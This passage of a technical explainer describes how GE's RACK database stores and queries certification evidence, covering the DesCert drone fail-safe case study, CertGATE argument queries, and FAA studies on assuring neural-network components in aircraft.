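Whether Sys-R-1 is a problem depends on the project's plan, which might require separate tests at system level. The query can also miss failed tests. If Sw-R-1 had a second test that failed, MINUS would still remove Sw-R-1 from the results because of the first test. A certifier therefore needs another query that looks for failures.

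### What nodegroups can't express

Users can build queries like these on SemTK's canvas, and SemTK writes the SPARQL, putting the most specific lines first so that queries run faster. Cuddihy and colleagues found that their first, unordered queries ran for several minutes on Fuseki, the triplestore that RACK uses, and then timed out. Responses were fast once SemTK ordered the lines. GE's team did not publish query times for the military dataset.

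Nodegroups cover only part of SPARQL, and some combinations that look sensible on the canvas give wrong answers. GE Research gives the example of finding cats that are named Fluffy or have no kittens. Drawing this query the obvious way returns every cat, because of a SPARQL rule about what MINUS can subtract from. Drawing the two conditions as separate pictures fixes the problem. A certifier looking for requirements that are marked critical or lack a test could make the same mistake. The query would run without an error message, so it is worth trying first on a small dataset with a known answer.

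SemTK can return an answer as a graph, but it does not draw a chain of links as a single link. If it did, a requirement three layers down might appear to satisfy the top one directly.

### Predefined queries and reports

RACK comes with more than 30 queries, and many users therefore never need to draw their own. About a dozen follow up on the cardinality check, for example by giving more details about requirements without a description. Others apply rules that are awkward to write in SADL, such as finding requirements that neither satisfy another requirement nor govern part of the system. Some queries display the structure of the evidence. One starts from a hazard and shows where it came from and which requirements are meant to mitigate it.

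The queries closest to an assurance case list requirements with no tests, with failed tests or with no passed tests. Some queries have a blank for the user to fill in. For example, a user can enter the high-level requirement HLR-1 from the turnstile data and get the requirements beneath it.

A report runs a group of queries in one step and puts the results on a page. The person who loads the data might use one report to check that everything arrived intact, and a certifier might use another to check that every system has requirements with passing tests. Users can define a query's success by the number of rows it returns. For example, a query for bad data succeeds if it returns none.

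Reports can also include a count of the items in each class. It belongs near the top, where readers would notice a gap like the turnstile's missing requirements.

### The one-click page and RITE

GE's team had expected other teams to struggle most with triples, and CSV templates largely solved that problem. It also provided programming interfaces and command-line tools. But some users still had trouble with installation, and the team said the turning point was a simple web page. A user selects an ingestion package, loads it with one click, and checks the data with another. The team did not report how many people had been stuck or how much time the page saved.

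The page makes it easier to load a package, but someone still has to create the package by writing the manifest, putting the files in order and making sure that the columns match the ontology. In 2023 GE's team was developing the RACK Integrated Certification Environment (RITE) to help with this work. RITE combines the SADL editor with RACK, so a user can change the ontology and immediately try it on sample data. It also helps users assemble packages, which can contain hundreds of files.

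## How the ARCOS teams and an FAA study used RACK

Three ARCOS teams loaded evidence into RACK, and one of them, DesCert, left a detailed record of what it stored. Its members came from the research institute SRI International, Honeywell Research and the University of Washington. They worked on new software, so they could produce evidence during design instead of collecting it afterwards.

### DesCert and the drone

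The team's case study was a fail-safe module for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. When the module detects a low battery, lost GPS, lost contact with the ground station, or flight outside the permitted area, it makes the drone hover, return to its launch site, or land. The team used a simulator rather than a real drone.

The team wrote the module's requirements in CLEAR, a restricted form of English with a grammar strict enough for a program to analyze. Writing them this way revealed that the original plan, for a drone with a low battery to return to its launch site, wouldn't work without GPS. The team therefore added a separate state in which a drone with a low battery and no GPS lands immediately.

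A tool called Text2Test then generated tests from the requirements. The battery requirements have thresholds at levels 20 and 50, and several tests lie just on either side of them:

| GPS | Battery level | Expected state |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 20.01 | Return to launch |
| Available | 19.99 | Land immediately |
| Lost | 49.99 | Land immediately |
| Lost | 50.01 | Normal flight |

The last row is correct only for the battery requirements. It looks wrong for a drone without GPS because the GPS requirements, which the team kept in a separate set, require the drone to hover after three seconds without a signal. Anyone who finds this test in RACK needs the link to its requirement set to make sense of it.

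Text2Test's other results also need careful interpretation. The tool found no contradictions, but it reported the battery requirements as incomplete because they included no command for a drone with GPS and a battery level of 51. Another set of requirements covers that case, which is normal flight. The tool's June 2021 status report for the battery set put requirements coverage at about 65 percent.

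Text2Test also translated the requirements into a model for Sally, a model checker. Sally tries to prove that a model can never break a given rule, and can produce a counterexample if the rule fails. One rule was that the drone must not be in normal flight when its battery is below a certain level.

### What DesCert added to the ontology

RACK's core classes couldn't express all of this. *DesCert* gives the use of tools as an example of something they didn't cover well enough. The team's main addition was a class for properties, which are statements that must hold for some artifact. A generic property, such as freedom from contradictions, applies to any set of requirements. A specific property, such as the battery rule, applies to one application. In the extended ontology, the Sally check looks roughly like this, with simplified names:

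```
BatteryModel    wasDerivedFrom    BatteryRequirements
BatteryRule     propertyScope     BatteryRequirements
SallyRun        used              BatteryModel
SallyRun        used              BatteryRule
SallyOutput     wasGeneratedBy    SallyRun
```

Someone who finds SallyOutput can follow the links to see which rule Sally checked and which requirements the model came from. The links don't connect the result to the drone's code. The result also depends on the translation from CLEAR to Sally, and the team had not yet certified that the translation was sound.

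The team loaded only metadata into RACK, such as requirement labels, trace links, tool settings and references to files. It kept the requirements, proofs and code themselves in a separate directory. A certifier who wants to read a proof therefore needs that directory as well as the database.

### Loading evidence with each build

The DesCert team wanted the evidence to stay current as the code changed, so it wrote plugins for Gradle, a tool that automates software builds. One plugin runs Randoop, which generates tests from random sequences of calls to a program. Another runs Daikon, which observes a running program and reports conditions that were true in every observation. A third plugin converts the results to fit DesCert's ontology and loads them into RACK.

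The team published a sample Randoop record that shows why tool settings belong in the database. The record lists 885 tests and zero error-revealing tests, but it also lists a setting that stops Randoop from outputting them, so the zero may reflect only that setting. Anyone who queried the count alone could conclude that Randoop had looked for bugs and found none.

By March 2022 the team had tried its code analysis tools only on isolated examples. It had not systematically produced evidence from source code, because the requirements and design had taken so much effort. The evidence for the drone therefore covered what the software should do far more fully than whether the code does it. Even so, ARCOS teams in Technical Area 4 (TA4) used this evidence to build prototype assurance cases.

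The DesCert team later extended its ontology to security. Shankar and Bhatt's *Software Assurance* describes how the ontology links an attack to the vulnerability it exploits, and the vulnerability to a control, such as encryption or a check on incoming data. The control is linked to a property that it must achieve, for example that no untrusted data reaches the logging library Log4j, and the property is linked to an analysis result that supports it. With these links in RACK, a user could search for vulnerabilities that have no control, or for controls that no analysis supports.

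### A-CERT and CertGATE

GrammaTech, which makes program analysis tools, supplied evidence through its A-CERT project. Lockheed Martin's CertGATE project linked fragments of an assurance argument to evidence in RACK. A supplier can deliver such fragments with its evidence, so the team building the full assurance case doesn't have to start from test results alone.

*Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs* (Castillo-Effen, 2024) explains that CertGATE separates generating evidence, constructing the argument, evaluating it and presenting it, so that each task can have its own specialized tool. CertGATE also has a query language for arguments. In one example, the claim that a system is secure depends on two narrower claims: that it uses strong encryption and that it has passed all security tests. Only the claim about tests has evidence. A query that checks whether every narrower claim has evidence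 returns "False", and a query for undeveloped claims returns the identifier of the encryption claim.

These queries complement RACK's search for requirements without tests, because they find gaps in the argument. They have a similar limit, since a claim backed by one weak report would pass the check. Castillo-Effen lists SPARQL among the possible query languages for the underlying database, but does not mention RACK.

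### Building arguments from the evidence

Three projects worked on the argument side: ARBITER at the research company STR, AACE at the aerospace group RTX, and Clarissa at Honeywell. They took evidence from RACK to use in assurance cases. Clarissa mapped the evidence into logic programs, which consist of facts and rules. Here is an invented example of the general idea:

```
verifies(test_1, sw_r_1).
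confirms(run_1, test_1).
result(run_1, passed).

supported(R) :- verifies(T, R), confirms(Run, T), result(Run, passed).
```

The first three lines are facts that could come directly from triples in RACK. The last line is a rule that a requirement R is supported if some test verifies it and a run of that test passed. A program can use these lines to conclude that sw_r_1 is supported and list the facts behind the conclusion, which gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. The person who writes the rule decides what counts as support, and this rule ignores failed tests.

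In 2024 GE's team presented its own work on synthesizing assurance cases from the triplestore. With synthesis, an engineer can write a general pattern once, such as "this requirement holds because its tests passed", and let software fill it in for thousands of requirements. But any weakness in the pattern appears in every argument built from it, so reviewers should examine the pattern more closely than they would a single argument.

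A demonstration the same year combined RACK with the Evidential Tool Bus, software that SRI developed with the German research institute fortiss. The bus passed DesCert evidence through RACK. As Shankar and Bhatt explain, the bus connects analysis tools and uses their results to support claims. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic programming language, and resemble the one above, except that a condition can start a tool. For instance, if a claim depends on a model having a certain property, the bus can run a model checker to check for it. The bus uses Git to identify the exact version of each file.

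A RACK query can find only results that somebody has already loaded, while the bus can produce a missing one. Teams that don't use the bus can find the results in RACK.

### The FAA study of neural networks

GE also used RACK in a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to certify aircraft components that contain neural networks. DO-178C has no clear approach for such components, because their behavior comes from training data instead of code written to meet a requirement. The FAA paid for the study, but the findings are GE's and not FAA policy.

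The example was a backup power supply that keeps a flight data recorder running for 10 minutes after the aircraft's main power fails. GE added a battery monitor with two neural networks to reduce unnecessary charging and maintenance. One network estimates how much charge is left, and the monitor triggers a full recharge at 30 percent or less. The other estimates the battery's health, which is its capacity as a percentage of a new battery's, and the monitor signals that maintenance is needed when this falls to 70 percent.

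GE used NASA measurements of four lithium-ion batteries to train and test both networks. It trained the health network on three batteries and the charge network on only one, then tested each on the rest. NASA planned to end its experiments when a battery's capacity had fallen to about 70 percent, which is also the monitor's threshold for maintenance. A reviewer would want to know how many measurements are below that threshold, since the health network has to recognize batteries that have passed it.

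GE deliberately chose an example in which failure would have minor consequences. This put the software at level D, the lowest of the four levels for which DO-178C sets objectives.

### The Overarching Properties

For the neural networks, GE turned to the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA have been developing as an alternative to detailed lists of objectives. A product is suitable for an aircraft if its developers can show that it has all three properties. GE worked out what each would require of a neural network component:

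| Property | Meaning | What GE's argument requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behavior is what stakeholders want | Complete requirements that can be verified, training data free of malicious inputs, and a way to handle unusual inputs |
| Correctness | The product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions | The intended training data, test data that represent real operation, and results that meet the requirements |
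| Innocuity | Any part that the specification doesn't call for has no unacceptable impact | A list of the ways the component can fail, and requirements that mitigate them |

Innocuity is the hardest to show. In ordinary code, a reviewer can point to a function that no requirement calls for and ask what it does. Reviewers usually cannot pick out such a part of a neural network, so GE argued indirectly that if the engineers have found every way the component can fail, the requirements mitigate every failure, and the component meets its requirements, then no part of it can have an unacceptable impact. Paul and colleagues call this "an ad-hoc solution". It depends on a complete list of failures, and completeness is hard to prove.

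GE also dropped two conditions for the battery monitor, including the one about malicious training data. It reasoned that training data serve as low-level requirements, whose quality developers don't usually have to review at level D. Dropping them may be acceptable for a backup battery, but the comparison is loose because a person can spot a mistake in a low-level requirement much more easily than in thousands of battery measurements.

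### Hazards and requirements in RACK

GE wrote the hazards and requirements in SADL, extending RACK's core ontology. The core class for hazards stored severity as a number from 0 to 1, whereas aviation uses five categories from negligible to catastrophic, so GE added a class with those five values. It also added subclasses for system requirements and for high-level and low-level software requirements. Here is one hazard and one requirement in simplified form:

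```
LossOfBackupPower is a HAZARD
    with severityClassification Minor.

BHM-HLR-01 is a SoftwareHighLevelRequirement
    with satisfies RIPS-08
    with mitigates LossOfBackupPower.
```

BHM-HLR-01 requires the battery monitor to call for maintenance when the battery's health is below 70 percent. It satisfies RIPS-08, which requires the power supply to turn on a maintenance signal when the battery needs replacing.

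GE ran two queries on this data in RACK. One followed the "satisfies" links from software requirements to system requirements, and the other followed the "mitigates" links from requirements to hazards. The queries let a certifier check why a requirement exists and what hazard it addresses.

The links are only as good as the tables they come from. In GE's sample tables, BHM-HLR-01 mitigates the loss of backup power, but RIPS-08, the requirement that BHM-HLR-01 satisfies, has no "mitigates" link to any hazard. A query that followed only "mitigates" links would leave out RIPS-08, and someone reviewing a change to that requirement could wrongly conclude that it had no bearing on safety. A query that also followed "satisfies" links would find the connection.

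Neither query dealt with how well the networks perform. GE drew its arguments for the three properties as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation and marked in red the goals for which it had produced no evidence. It planned tools to generate such diagrams once the arguments and evidence were in RACK, but had not built them for this study. GE used RACK here to store and trace the requirements and hazards.

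### The runway study

In July 2026, Paul, Prince and colleagues published a follow-up report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which uses a much more dangerous example. In this hypothetical system, a neural network uses camera images to help steer an aircraft toward the center of the runway after touchdown. Failure could be catastrophic, so the system falls under level A, the strictest.

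GE had to change its argument for innocuity for the new example. A network can give a wrong answer even for an ordinary image, and nothing inside the component can reliably detect the mistake. GE therefore allowed other parts of the aircraft to mitigate such failures. In the example, three cameras feed three separate perception systems, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three disagree for 10 cycles in a row. This would not catch a mistake that all three systems shared. GE presents the triple design only as a simple illustration.

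GE again used RACK's ontology. An appendix contains SADL files for the system, its hazards and its requirements, and a new class for arguments about intent. Paul and colleagues write that users can load these files into RACK to synthesize assurance cases once there is evidence to support the arguments. The files do not include a finished assurance case.

The requirements in the appendix have no "satisfies" or "mitigates" links, so the two queries from the 2023 study would return nothing. The neural network and the filter that protects it from unusual inputs both have the identifier "RPS-ANN". RACK's standard templates look items up by identifier, so anyone who later tried to attach a test result to the network could have difficulty.

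### Use after ARCOS

The runway report shows that GE engineers were still writing data for RACK's ontology in 2026, two years after the latest date on the repository's front page. The report came from the organization that created RACK, so it is weak evidence of adoption elsewhere.

Lockheed Martin, which had worked with RACK in ARCOS, reported pilot use of a certification suite called ArcCert in 2026. The abstract does not mention RACK. The company's part in ARCOS makes a connection possible but doesn't establish that ArcCert uses RACK.
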